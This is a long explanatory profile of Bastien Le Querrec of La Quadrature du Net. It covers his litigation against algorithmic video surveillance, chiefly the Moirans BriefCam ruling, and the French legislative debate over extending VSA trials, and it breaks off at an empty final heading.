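# Bastien Le Querrec, jurist at La Quadrature du Net: his work and public positions on algorithmic video surveillance

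## His legal training and his role at La Quadrature du Net

Bastien Le Querrec is a French jurist who specialises in public law, which governs what the state and local authorities may do. He works for La Quadrature du Net, a Paris association that opposes surveillance and censorship, at first on the internet and increasingly in the street. In 2021, he and the association sued the town of Moirans, in the Isère, over software that searches its street-camera recordings. The administrative court in Grenoble ruled in their favour in January 2025. He also writes and speaks about police technology, the retention of communications data and the moderation of social networks.

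### The association

Half a dozen activists founded La Quadrature du Net in 2008. One of their first fights was against the HADOPI law, which set up a public authority to warn, and eventually penalise, people who shared copyrighted works online. The name is a pun on squaring the circle, because the founders thought it impossible to control the flow of information by law and technology without damaging public freedoms. The group became a declared association in 2013 and now has a budget of about €500,000 a year, according to its *About us* page.

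Most of that money comes from individuals. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Bilan d'activités 2024*, donations brought in €310,000 that year, or 60% of income, and private foundations supplied another 38%. Gifts to the association are not tax-deductible. The foundations include the Open Society Foundations and the Digital Freedom Fund, and the latter paid specifically towards a lawsuit over the algorithm that scores recipients of family benefits. At the end of 2024 the association had 17 members and 11 employees, which is small for the number of cases it runs.

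In 2019 La Quadrature du Net launched Technopolice, a campaign to document the police technology that French towns buy. It relies mainly on the right of access to administrative documents, asking authorities for tender documents and technical specifications to work out what a town has bought and how the town plans to use it. Local groups in Marseille, Lyon and the Paris region run the campaign in their own areas.

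Technopolice soon came to focus on algorithmic video surveillance (VSA, from the French *vidéosurveillance algorithmique*), software that automatically analyses camera images to detect events or find people and objects. If someone leaves a suitcase on a station platform, for example, an ordinary camera films it, and an operator may or may not notice. VSA software detects the suitcase, measures how long it has been unattended, and alerts the operator. Programmers can also set it to detect fires, crowd movements and people entering restricted areas, according to a press report on Modern Ghana. The authorities want to use VSA to monitor a growing number of cameras, as Sorbonne University's *Algorithmic video surveillance* explains, and France authorised it experimentally for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games.

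In 2024 La Quadrature du Net filed a complaint about Prevent PCP, a European procurement project that had put luggage-detection systems into large stations, including the Gare du Nord and the Gare de Lyon in Paris. According to the association, those systems worked by identifying and following the owners of the bags. A tool described as detecting objects may therefore rely on tracking people, and much of the legal argument about VSA depends on that point. Other programs analyze recordings after the event. BriefCam, which Moirans used, lets an operator filter footage by a person's clothing, gender, general appearance or face, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* (2025).

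Officials and vendors have tended to speak of "intelligent video protection". La Quadrature du Net counts it as a success of 2024 that journalists and even politicians adopted its own term, "algorithmic video surveillance", instead.

### Parliament, the regulator and the courts

The association lobbies before a law passes and litigates afterwards. La Quadrature du Net (2023) sent every member of parliament a technical and legal note on VSA in January 2023, when the Olympics bill was coming up. La Quadrature du Net (2024) described the campaign against that bill as a way to expose the dangers of biometric surveillance. In November 2024, the association wrote to deputies again about a transport security bill. La Quadrature du Net's *Note sur l’article 9 de la proposition de loi* (2024) argued against a clause that would have opened a new VSA trial for judicial requisitions, which are orders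 by a prosecutor or investigating officer to hand over material for a criminal inquiry.

By its own account, La Quadrature du Net has had little success in parliament. La Quadrature du Net (2026) conceded that its campaign against the 2025 drug-trafficking laws drew press attention but did not stop most of the provisions it opposed. The government also used a transport bill to seek an extension of the Olympic VSA trial to 2027, despite an official evaluation that La Quadrature du Net (2026) called rather negative. In its 2024 report, the association said it had put most of its energy that year into a public campaign because political decisions were difficult to influence.

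Litigation has gone somewhat better, and two institutions matter there. The first is the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), France's data protection authority, which receives complaints and can impose fines. It can also give its view to a court, as it did in the Moirans case, though the judges need not follow it. In September 2023 the CNIL concluded that Orléans could not lawfully link automated microphones to its street cameras. In 2024 the city's administrative court annulled the agreement behind the project, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net. The association nevertheless accuses the CNIL of letting unlawful VSA projects multiply while helping the government to legalise the technique.

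The Conseil d'État is France's highest administrative court, and it also advises the government on bills and decrees. A dispute with a town normally begins in a local administrative court, may go to an administrative court of appeal and can end at the Conseil d'État. A challenge to a national decree generally starts at the Conseil d'État. These cases can take many years. The association challenged the HADOPI system there in August 2019. The judges referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2021, and the European court answered in April 2024, largely in favour of the system. The Conseil d'État (2026) gave its decision on 30 April 2026, nearly seven years after the case began.

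The association has also lost cases. In December 2024 the Conseil d'État rejected its challenge to the decree implementing the law on drones, and the administrative court in Marseille rejected its case against the city's algorithmic video surveillance. The association has appealed the Marseille ruling.

### From doctoral research to the paid staff

Le Querrec's background is in administrative law. An undated profile on about:intel, a European discussion site on intelligence and surveillance, describes him as a doctoral student in public law at Université Grenoble Alpes, working on "algorithmic decisions of the administration and their impacts on human rights". It also lists him as a member of La Quadrature du Net's litigation team.

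Beyond cameras, the research field includes any case where a public body uses a calculation to decide something about a person, such as whether they get a benefit or a school place. A report by the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, available on Vie publique, describes the two main sets of rules. Data protection law applies whenever the body processes personal data, under the CNIL's supervision. A 2016 statute on digital government adds duties whenever an algorithm makes an individual administrative decision or helps an official make one, whether or not personal data are involved. Someone with this training will tend to ask which law permits a new system and who can check it. Those questions come up again in the Moirans case.

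The public record does not show whether he finished the doctorate. Neither the profile nor the later notes on him give a thesis title, a supervisor or a defence date.

Le Querrec has been a member of La Quadrature du Net since 2019, the year Technopolice began, according to his author note in *Après-demain* (2023), a review published by the Fondation Seligmann. The note describes him as a public-law jurist who works notably in the association's litigation (*contentieux*) group. The association now lists him as a "legal expert" on its paid operational team, alongside Noémie Levain, who has the same title. He already had that title in an earlier version of the list, which was online while the association was still preparing its 2023 activity report. This suggests he was on the payroll by early 2024 at the latest. He may have been on it sooner, since nothing in the 2023 note rules that out.

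### A jurist among members and outside counsel

"Legal expert" translates the French *juriste*, a person trained in law who does legal work without belonging to the bar. An *avocat* belongs to a bar, is bound by its professional rules and can represent clients in court. A juriste may know as much law as an avocat, and can analyse a bill, draft a complaint to the CNIL or plan a lawsuit. But the association turns to an avocat when it wants someone to represent it in court.

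The association's members debate and set its strategy. The paid team carries it out day to day by following legislation, running campaigns and workshops, and handling communication. For major lawsuits, the association brings in outside counsel, often Alexis FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh of the Paris bar.

In April 2021, the avocat FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh (2021) submitted *Observations complémentaires* to the Conseil d'État for La Quadrature du Net, French Data Network (a non-profit internet provider), a federation of such providers, and another provider, Igwan.net. The case concerned, among other things, French rules on connection data, which includes who contacted whom and when but not the content of the communication. In *Observations à la suite du mémoire de la CNIL*, FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh (2025) answered the regulator's brief in the Moirans case on behalf of the association and Le Querrec. The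 judgment of the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) also names FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh as the avocat for both claimants.

In the Moirans case, Le Querrec was both a claimant and a jurist on the staff of the other claimant. The briefs carry the avocat's name and don't show who did the research or suggested which point, so they don't establish that the arguments were his. The same caution applies to the association's notes to parliament and activity reports, which are unsigned. He very likely contributed to some of them, but the association is their author.

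### Speaking for the association

Le Querrec often speaks for La Quadrature du Net in public, but "spokesperson" does not appear to be his title. The association's staff list includes a communication director, Marne Strazielle, but no spokesperson. In the report on Modern Ghana, which quotes him on the risk that VSA will focus on "certain categories within the population", he is described only as being "of" the association. Parliament described him as a *juriste*.

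His earliest dated public appearance in the role was in 2020, before the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an assembly of unions, employers and associations that advises the French government and parliament. The council's section for economic activities questioned him and Benoît Piedallu while preparing an opinion on the economy and governance of data. CESE's *La Quadrature du Net*, published on 16 September 2020, presents both men only as members of the association.

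*Bastien Le Querrec*, his page in the academic index Isidore, lists two articles. He published the first on 16 March 2021 with the law professor Serge Slama and others, about a decree that allowed software to count face masks on public transport. The second, published in Après-demain in 2023, explains why centralised social networks fail at moderation. He also gave a talk on the Conseil d'État in 2022.

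The fullest record of him at work in public comes from 25 March 2026, when he testified under oath before a National Assembly committee of inquiry on France's dependence on foreign digital technology. He appeared alongside representatives of Amnesty International and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, France's human rights league. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026), he spent a good part of his time on a procedural problem, what happens to a complaint after it is filed.

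His example was five complaints that the association had lodged in 2018, on behalf of 10,000 people, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The large platforms relied on users' consent to profile them for advertising. Under the GDPR, consent has to be free, and the association argued that it cannot be free if refusing means losing access to the service. In Le Querrec's view, the regulators hardly needed to investigate, because they could see the problem in the terms of use.

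After eight years, the results were patchy. Microsoft had received a penalty through its subsidiary LinkedIn in October 2024. Luxembourg's regulator had fined Amazon more than €740 million, but a court there annulled the fine over a procedural defect about ten days before the hearing. He said the court had nonetheless accepted that Amazon broke the rules. Complaints sent to Ireland, where many of the companies have their European base, had mostly produced no result, and Apple had still received no penalty. He blamed high turnover at the Irish authority and staff moving to and from industry.

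He also objected that the complainants are not parties to the proceedings. The association learned from the press that Luxembourg was preparing to fine Amazon, and later that it had done so. The CNIL, its official contact, confirmed the news only afterwards, and the association had still not received a copy of the decision. This is a serious handicap for an organisation that works by obtaining documents and testing them in court, and it helps explain why Le Querrec told the deputies that the GDPR suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from any fault in its principles. The association had filed the complaints the year before he joined, and at the hearing he was reporting on its work.

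Two months later he published a long legal analysis under his own name, co-written with the avocat from the Moirans case. *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* (FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, 2026) examines how France applies the EU directive on personal data in policing and criminal justice. It covers people's rights over data the police hold about them, the rule that police may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and the need for a legal basis, meaning a sufficiently clear and foreseeable legal rule that permits the processing. European Digital Rights, a network of associations to which La Quadrature du Net belongs, hosts the report on its website.

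## The case against Moirans over the BriefCam software

Moirans did not announce that it was using BriefCam, so anyone challenging the software's legality first had to show that the town had it. The town's contract for street cameras did not name the program, and automated image analysis had not come up at any council meeting, according to *Briefcam à Moirans (38)*, an unsigned thread on the Technopolice forum. A 2020 guide by AN2V, a French video-surveillance association, did list the town as a customer of a BriefCam reseller.

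### The requests for documents

Le Querrec wrote to the mayor on 25 July 2020 to ask for the town's documents on video surveillance and BriefCam. When a French authority refuses such a request or answers only part of it, the applicant can turn to the CADA, an independent commission on access to administrative documents.

The town released its papers in batches. According to the forum thread, it had blacked out 52 pages of the technical specifications and all of the maintenance contract except its cover. But the minutes of its meetings about the camera works were legible. According to the minutes of 28 August 2018, the contractor, SPIE CityNetworks, was to supply a cost statement that included the BriefCam software. By September a demonstration was planned for 17 October, and minutes released later put the launch in January or February 2019. The thread's author concluded that a town can sign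 an ordinary camera contract and end up with analysis software that the tender documents never mentioned.

The court gives 25 February 2021 as the date of Le Querrec's second request, but the claimants' list of exhibits gives it as the date the mayor refused to release BriefCam's user manual. Le Querrec had also asked the CNIL for its documents on Moirans, and it replied on 26 February. The claimants first relied on an English version of the manual that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, had put online. The town later produced a French version, dated June 2018, in a separate case.

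### A decision that nobody had published

On 5 August 2021, Le Querrec and La Quadrature du Net filed an action for annulment (*recours pour excès de pouvoir*), which asks an administrative court to strike down an unlawful public decision. They also asked the court to order Moirans to stop using the software, with a penalty of €1,024 for each day of delay. They had no decision to show the judges because the town had never formally adopted one, and the town argued that the claim must therefore fail.

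Under the French administrative law doctrine of the *décision révélée*, or "revealed decision", a court can review a decision that nobody wrote down if the authority's conduct shows that it must have made one. Here the evidence was the minutes, two letters from the mayor to the CADA, and the record of a CNIL inspection on 7 November 2023. From these, the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) concluded that Moirans had decided to install BriefCam at the end of 2018 and had deployed it during 2019. The judges added that the decision had legal effects on residents even if face recognition was switched off.

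The town also argued that even if there was a decision, it was part of the camera contract, which opponents should have challenged within two months of the award notice of 12 April 2018. On that view, the claim was more than three years late. But the contract only required software for controlling the cameras and masking parts of the image, and BriefCam does far more. The town had made the same point when arguing that no decision existed, so its two objections conflicted.

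Moirans also disputed the claimants' standing, meaning a sufficient interest in the outcome to bring the case. The court accepted Le Querrec's standing as a resident whom the town's cameras could film. A national association cannot normally challenge a decision that applies only in one place, but there is an exception for decisions that raise questions, particularly about public freedoms, that go beyond local circumstances. The court applied this exception because the association's statutes commit it to defending privacy and personal data, and because the use of BriefCam raised questions of principle.

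A resident alone could therefore have brought the case. The ruling on the association matters more for other towns, because it gives La Quadrature du Net an argument for suing where no resident is willing to. The Ligue des droits de l'homme, a judges' union and a lawyers' union joined the case in support in February 2024, and the court admitted them too.

### How BriefCam searches recordings

BriefCam has three modules. Review can search video across several cameras, search by similarity of appearance, and recognize faces. Research turns video into figures, such as how long people stay in an area or which paths they take, and displays the trends on a dashboard. Respond alerts users to events they have chosen to watch for.

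Review's filters cover sex, size, the type and colour of clothing, and movement. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh told the court that, according to the French manual, an operator can choose between man, woman, boy and girl, and can filter by direction, speed or loitering. In an article that the claimants filed as evidence, the legal scholar Robin Médard Inghilterra lists finer attributes, including backpacks, handbags, hats, sleeve length, and trousers or skirts.

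Suppose someone smashes a bus shelter at night, and a witness remembers a man in a red jacket with a backpack. An officer using Review can pick the cameras and hours, then filter for men, red clothing and backpacks, instead of watching the night's recordings camera by camera. The program can display the results as a "synopsis", a condensed video in which people who passed at different times appear together.

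The officer spots a likely suspect near the shelter, selects him and runs the "similarity of appearance" search, which looks for similar figures in the recordings from other cameras. From the places and times of the matches, the officer can work out where the man came from and where he went, without needing his name or a clear view of his face. A tolerance setting controls how close a match has to be. A loose setting is less likely to miss the man when the light changes, but it also returns more strangers in similar jackets.

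The CNIL's inspectors found that Moirans was using BriefCam to analyse recordings from 38 cameras. The municipal police used it mainly in cases of illegal dumping and damage to street furniture, and to read number plates. The town also used it, under an agreement with the state, for the gendarmerie, the national force that polices much of small-town France.

### The town's defence

Moirans argued that it was not using the parts of BriefCam that people worried about. Face recognition required a separate licence, and the town had not activated Research or Respond. It produced statements from the head of its municipal police and video service to that effect. The town said that merely having the software therefore did not amount to processing personal data, so data protection law did not apply.

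The judges could reject the argument without doubting the statements. An image of a person is personal data if it allows someone to identify them, whatever the town then does with it. The town admitted using Review, which organises, compares and links those images. The court treated this as processing separate from filming and recording, so a town's permission to film does not allow it to analyse the images.

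### The CNIL steps in

The CNIL sent its observations to the court on 2 December 2024, four days before the planned hearing, which the court moved to 20 December. According to FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh, the regulator told the judges that searching recordings for a person by appearance did not involve biometric data. It also considered such searches "acceptable" when a town ran them in response to a judicial requisition.

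Three days later the CNIL published *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024), which set out its general position and described inspections of eight unnamed towns. The regulator had found no use of face recognition in any of them, but had given six formal notice to correct breaches of the law.

The CNIL considered it unlawful in principle, as the law stood, for towns to use the software to automatically detect suspected offences or "abnormal" events, such as illegal parking or gatherings. It considered counting pedestrians and vehicles for statistics lawful if the town informed the public properly. A town could also search recordings automatically to answer a judicial requisition, for instance to find a number plate, if the search was necessary and the system secure. But municipal police could not run such searches on their own initiative, because they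 have no power to conduct criminal investigations.

The CNIL's position gave Moirans only limited support. The inspectors had found the municipal police using BriefCam mainly to investigate dumped rubbish and vandalism. On the CNIL's view, those searches were unlawful unless a prosecutor or investigating officer had ordered each one, which seems unlikely for dumped rubbish. The regulator also mentioned a formal notice to Moirans in its observations, so the town was presumably one of the six. It did not give the court a copy of the notice, and the claimants complained that neither they nor the judges could check its contents.

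### Does a search by appearance use biometric data?

French law allows the police to process biometric data that uniquely identify a person only when absolutely necessary, with safeguards, and generally with specific legal authorisation. If BriefCam's appearance search counts as such processing, a town would find it very hard to justify.

FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh answered the CNIL on 16 December with a test taken from the EU and French definitions. Data are biometric if they meet three conditions:

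- they result from specific technical processing;
- they relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics;
- they allow or confirm that person's unique identification.

The claimants argue that BriefCam meets all of these criteria. They say it processes images specifically to describe how people look, with filters based on clothing, age, sex and movement. In their view, the search is meant to pick one person out of a crowd, whom the operator can then view separately from the rest of the picture.

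Most of the disagreement is about "unique identification". The claimants argued that distinguishing one person from everyone else is enough, even without a name. They compared searching by body and clothing to face recognition, which uses biometric data even when the system has no database of names to match the face against, and saw no reason to treat the two differently. They also argued that, even if the court disagreed, the data were at least sensitive.

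The comparison is good but not decisive. A face belongs to one person and changes slowly, while dozens of people in the same town may own a red jacket, and they can take it off. A filter for men in red jackets describes a group, which is hard to call unique identification. The similarity search is a stronger example for the claimants, because it starts from one chosen person and looks for that person elsewhere. But it may return several people, and the operator decides which one is right.

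The gendarmerie provided some unexpected support for the claimants. The CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), a formal notice to the Interior Ministry, deals with an investigation unit that had used BriefCam's face recognition once, during the riots of summer 2023. The unit told inspectors that in practice the function worked more like the software's similarity-of-appearance function, since it even accepted a photograph of someone from behind. The CNIL was not persuaded and held that the unit had used face recognition unlawfully. But if trained investigators find the two functions hard to tell apart, a legal rule that forbids one and permits the other may be hard to apply. The CNIL could not examine the similarity function at that unit, which had removed its BriefCam equipment in March 2024.

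### Who may search the footage for an investigation?

The CNIL inferred from the rules on judicial requisitions that a town may use software to find the images that investigators have asked for. A practical argument for this is that software can find every appearance of a certain car on a certain evening more quickly than a person searching the recordings.

The claimants argue that this confuses handing over evidence with investigating. A town can give investigators the recordings it holds, but deciding which images are useful is investigative work, whether an employee does it by eye or with a filter. In their view, a town has no power to do that work, even under a requisition. The same argument would rule out an employee fast-forwarding through a tape to look for a car, and a court may not accept that.

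The parties also disagreed about a category of police software called *logiciels de rapprochement judiciaire*, programs that help investigators connect information from criminal inquiries. In its notice to the Interior Ministry, the CNIL had reasoned that video analysis software could fall into this category. The police could then use it lawfully, but only investigating officers may operate it, and the magistrate in charge must authorise its use case by case. The ministry had been using such software since 2015 but only concluded in January 2023 that these rules applied.

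The claimants had two objections to extending this to Moirans. The code reserves these programs for the national police, the gendarmerie and certain financial investigators, so a town could not use them. It also describes them as tools for comparing information about *modes opératoires*, the ways offenders commit their crimes. BriefCam compares how people look and move, and its manual does not mention analysing criminal methods. The first objection is stronger because it rests on the code's list of bodies rather than on an interpretation of the software.

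The claimants also cited a transport security bill then before the National Assembly, which had contained an article allowing the state railway and the Paris transport operator to analyse recordings in response to requisitions. They argued that nobody would have needed to propose the article if the code already permitted this. The argument supports their reading but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write a rule to remove doubt.

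### The hearing and the judgment

Le Querrec spoke for himself at the hearing on 20 December 2024. The judgment lists remarks from him and the town's lawyer, but none from a lawyer of his own. It refers to him only as "M. B...", but his full name appears in the claimants' brief. The town sent the court a further note on 2 January 2025.

The court ruled on 24 January 2025. Some press accounts get details of the case wrong. ID Tech Wire's *French court rules Briefcam’s AI surveillance system illegal* dates the decision to 30 January and the start of the case to 2022. It also describes the software as automatically detecting loitering and unattended objects, although the court examined its use in Moirans to search recordings.

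The judges began from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public authority that collects and processes personal data interferes with that right, and may do so only for legitimate purposes and by proportionate means. The judges added that an authority must provide particular safeguards for privacy when it uses software that systematically analyses camera images and greatly increases the amount and precision of the information the authority can extract.

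Moirans had not defined an explicit purpose for BriefCam, limited the types of data, the area covered or the duration of the processing, or arranged to inform the public. The town pointed to the prefect's authorisation for its cameras, but this did not cover algorithmic analysis. It also relied on its rules for using the camera system, but these dated from 22 November 2018, before it deployed BriefCam, and did not mention algorithmic analysis. The court found breaches of Article 8, the EU directive on personal data in policing and the French data protection act of 1978.

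The court did not examine the claimants' other arguments because it had already found enough to annul the decision. It therefore did not decide whether an appearance search uses biometric data, or whether a town can use such software to answer a requisition. It also left open whether any law allows municipal police to analyse images algorithmically, and whether Moirans should have carried out a data protection impact assessment, which studies the risks to people's rights, before using the software.

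La Quadrature du Net read the ruling more broadly, saying in its statement the next day that the court had contradicted the CNIL "head-on", including on judicial investigations. That is true of the result in Moirans, where the town had to stop using BriefCam altogether, for the gendarmerie as well as for its own police. But the judgment contains no reasoning about requisitions. Another town could write down a purpose, set limits, inform its residents and argue that it had met the court's requirements. A court would then have to address the questions that the Grenoble judges did not need to answer.

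### After the ruling

The court annulled the mayor's decision and ordered Moirans to stop using BriefCam as soon as it received the judgment. It refused the daily penalty and awarded Le Querrec and the association €1,000 each towards their costs, though each had asked for €4,096. La Quadrature du Net (2025) counted the case as its second victory of this kind, after the one over Orléans's microphones. The court's president also mentioned the Moirans case in her introduction to the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble's *Bilan annuel 2025*.

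There is no public sign that the town appealed or commented on the ruling, although it could have done either without attracting attention. It is also unclear whether anyone has checked that the software is off.

La Quadrature du Net called on the CNIL to admit its mistake and penalise towns that kept using such software. The CNIL does not appear to have changed its position publicly, and the advice reaching town halls still follows it. *La vidéoprotection* (Delescluse and Conerardy, 2026), a guide for mayors written by two avocats and published in May 2026, says that towns may search recordings automatically to answer a judicial requisition. The search must be strictly necessary and stay within the terms of the requisition, and the system must be highly secure. The guide also says that "augmented" cameras, which can recognise silhouettes and movements, do not in principle fall under the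 ban on biometric processing as long as they do not identify anyone.

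## His public case against algorithmic video surveillance, and the replies

Only a small part of the public argument about VSA appears under Le Querrec's own name. In 2021 he co-wrote an article on software that counts face masks. In the Modern Ghana report he warned that VSA may single out certain groups, a risk that doesn't depend on face recognition. If a town sets its software to flag people who lie on the ground or stay in one place for a long time, many alerts will be about people who live on the street.

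According to the Assemblée nationale, he told deputies at its March 2026 hearing on the large platforms that surveillance systems have the same effects on citizens whether they come from a foreign state, the European Union or France. He was arguing against the idea that replacing American or Chinese capital with French capital would be enough. If the same reasoning applies to cameras, choosing a French supplier does nothing to protect the freedoms of a town's residents.

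Most of the rest of the public case comes from La Quadrature du Net, in texts that nobody signed.

### Counting masks on public transport

The prime minister's decree of 11 March 2021, made under the Covid state of emergency, allowed algorithmic analysis of camera images on public transport. Its stated purposes were to produce statistics and adapt public awareness measures. Five days later, Le Querrec, Serge Slama and others published an article on the decree. Its title, as listed on Isidore and translated into English, says that "intelligent" automated video "arrives (barely) masked". The pun suggests that they saw the health measure as a thin disguise for the arrival of VSA.

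The decree could seem harmless to people who judged it by its stated purposes. An operator might learn that 80% of passengers on a line wore masks and put up more posters where the figure was lower. It did not need to identify the unmasked passengers. But to calculate that percentage, software has to find each face in the image and classify it as covered or uncovered. Once the cameras, computers and contract are in place, looking for something else is largely a matter of changing the software, so people had reason to worry about what the equipment could be used for next.

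Winston Maxwell, who teaches law at the engineering school Télécom Paris, was more open to the technology. But *Smart video on trains, buses and subways* (Maxwell, 2021) also warns of a "ratchet effect", in which each new use of a technology makes it harder to go back. The summary of his interview describes the general law that the CNIL was then requesting as essential to guide the development of smart cities. The association shared his fear about where small uses might lead, but went on to oppose the legislation itself.

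### Does existing law allow it?

Towns have a reasonable argument that the law letting them film the street to protect the public also lets them use this software. An operator is already allowed to watch the screens all day looking for an abandoned bag, so it seems odd to forbid a program that points the bag out to him. The software adds no camera and records nothing new, and the operator still decides what to do.

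The administrative court in Grenoble rejected a version of this argument in the Moirans case, because it treated analysing images as separate from filming them. On 30 January 2026, the Conseil d'État went further, ruling that current law does not permit the system the city of Nice wanted to use at school entrances. Nice could not fix this with better paperwork, as a town in Moirans's position might, because only parliament could create the missing rule.

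The lower courts had been less consistent. La Quadrature du Net won its case over Orléans's microphones in July 2024 but lost its case over Marseille's algorithmic video surveillance. In November 2023, in an emergency case brought by associations and unions, the administrative court in Caen ordered Cœur Côte Fleurie, the group of municipalities around Deauville, to delete data it had processed with BriefCam. The Conseil d'État overturned the order a month later. This did not establish that the software was lawful, because an emergency judge considers only whether an authority is seriously and manifestly violating a fundamental freedom. No public source names Le Querrec in connection with any of these cases.

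It is harder to determine whether software may be used to analyse recorded images. In its report on a bill about cameras in shops, the law committee of the Assemblée nationale stated that investigators can already have software analyse stored footage in response to a judicial requisition. It relied on the code of criminal procedure and noted that the CNIL checks compliance. The CNIL's position is similar, but the claimants in Moirans had argued the opposite for towns. The Nice ruling does not obviously settle the question, because it concerned a system used to monitor a school entrance, not to fulfil an investigator's request.

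The argument that existing law is enough is now much weaker for live analysis. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found software that analyses shoppers' movements unlawful, including the kind sold by the French company Veesion, yet shops continue to install it on a large scale. Even supporters of VSA in shops now want a new statute. The deputy Paul Midy, for example, wants to give these products a legal framework, which would be unnecessary if they already had one.

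### Is a trial a step towards permanent use?

Parliament gave VSA its first statutory footing in Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023, on the Paris Olympics. The article allowed software to analyse images from street cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A decree then limited the software to eight things:

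- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- entry into a closed area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

Opposition deputies challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that checks statutes against the constitution, but Article 10 survived.

There is a good case for running a trial first. A trial with an end date, a short list of uses and an independent evaluation lets parliament find out whether such software works in a crowded station, which nobody can tell from a sales brochure, before it commits itself. To continue after the trial, parliament has to vote again in public.

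La Quadrature du Net (2024) replied that the trial was "not an experiment at all" but a manoeuvre to legalise, in small steps, equipment that the police and towns had already installed widely. This complaint is also about democratic debate, because if each extension looks minor, the public never decides whether it wants automated surveillance of the street.

Later events give this argument considerable support. The trial was due to end in March 2025. The government tried to extend it to 2027 through a transport security bill, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension on 24 April 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a submission on another law that the court had found no connection, even indirect, between the amendment and the original bill. Because the ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, the government could try again in a more suitable bill. It did so in the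 bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which revived the trial until 2027.

An Assemblée nationale paper on that bill gives some idea of the security case, noting that saboteurs attacked several high-speed rail lines the night before the 2024 opening ceremony. It also cautions that the lessons of 2024 would not fully transfer to 2030. The sabotage shows that large events face a real threat, but it does not show that software monitoring stations and streets would have prevented the attacks.

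Before the new period ended, the government proposed a longer one in its public order bill, known as RIPOST. The Sénat debated the relevant article on 20 May 2026 under a heading that referred to both "prolonging" and "widening" the trial. Parliament adopted the bill on 21 July. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, praised it as a choice of "intransigence" towards crime, according to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026). The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law in August.

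Article 50 of the final law extends the trial to 2030 and expands what it covers. Previously, the authorities could use VSA only around particular events, such as a football match, a concert or a festival. They can now also use it around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious threats to safety. An authorisation can last three months, compared with a few weeks before, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

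How far this reaches will depend on a list of buildings that the government must set by ministerial order. The list was still unknown when La Quadrature du Net reviewed the law in September 2026. The association expects it to be broad, and notes that officials had already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches. These choices are less absurd than the association implies, since a large concert can be a terrorist target. But if an ordinary pop concert qualifies, many stations and shopping centres probably will too.

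In May 2026, ten senators tabled a bill to move algorithmic video surveillance from trials to general use (Verzelen, Médevielle and colleagues, *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique*, 2026). The bill states this aim plainly, and it would give La Quadrature du Net the open debate it says the trials prevent.

The steps do not always succeed, and the attempt to allow VSA in shops is one example. *Amendement n° CL28* (Midy, 2026), by the rapporteur of the shops bill, would have limited this use to a trial until the end of 2031. Shops could have used VSA only to prevent theft, by detecting predetermined events in real time, in places particularly exposed to theft or assault. The law committee accepted the amendment, and the Assembly passed the bill. When the bill stalled, Midy tried to put its contents into the RIPOST law, but the joint committee of deputies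 and senators removed them.

La Quadrature du Net correctly predicted the direction of change. Over three years, parliament moved the end date from 2025 to 2030 and allowed algorithmic video surveillance in places where no event was taking place. This is weaker evidence of a concealed plan, since the government had to win a vote each time and lost one extension in court.

### Does the software work?

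The Paris police have a practical reason for wanting help, since the prefecture can draw on more than 30,000 cameras in the city and its inner suburbs, far more than its officers can watch. A caption to Hans Lucas' photo series *Les 30 000 caméras de la préfecture de police* gives the prefect's view that the software is only an aid, and that a police officer always examines the alerts it raises. Without the software, nobody may be looking at the right screen, so even an imperfect alert could be an improvement.

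The official evaluation of the Olympic trial, which the government received at the end of 2024, was lukewarm. In the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 2 février 2026*, a deputy critical of VSA quoted its finding that performance varied by use. For crowd movements, the evaluators described the results as "still uncertain and to be improved". La Quadrature du Net says the evaluation committee criticised the technology's effectiveness and usefulness.

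The eight tasks differ so much that the variation in results is unsurprising. To detect someone in a closed tunnel, the software only has to recognise a human figure inside a line an operator has drawn on the image, and almost anyone it finds there is worth checking. Crowd movements have no such clear boundary. The software has to distinguish panic from people running for a train, surging towards a stage or scattering when it rains.

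Another difficulty is that abandoned bags are rare. Suppose passengers in a station put down 10,000 bags in a day and abandon ten of them. A program that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will raise about 109 alerts, of which only nine are genuine. It would look very accurate in a test, yet about eleven in twelve of its alerts would be false. A station might accept that, because checking a bag on screen takes seconds and missing a bomb would be a disaster. It would be much harder to accept if every alert sent officers to question a person.

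Supporters can fairly say that a mediocre first result is a reason to continue testing, because software improves and the Games lasted only a few weeks. But the government sought the first extension after receiving the evaluation, and parliament has since extended and widened the trial. If poor results justify more testing and good results would justify permanent use, it is hard to see what result would end the trial. La Quadrature du Net has also asked whether the evaluation committee will continue its work under the RIPOST law. Without the committee, parliament would have little evidence to rely on in 2030.

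La Quadrature du Net has called algorithmic video surveillance an "ineffective tool", yet also treats it as a historic expansion of state power. These objections are in tension but compatible, because the software may be bad at finding a rare bomb and quite good at finding people who sit on the pavement every day. More accurate software would answer the first objection but strengthen the second, so a government that responds only with accuracy figures will not satisfy the association.

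### Safeguards or a ban

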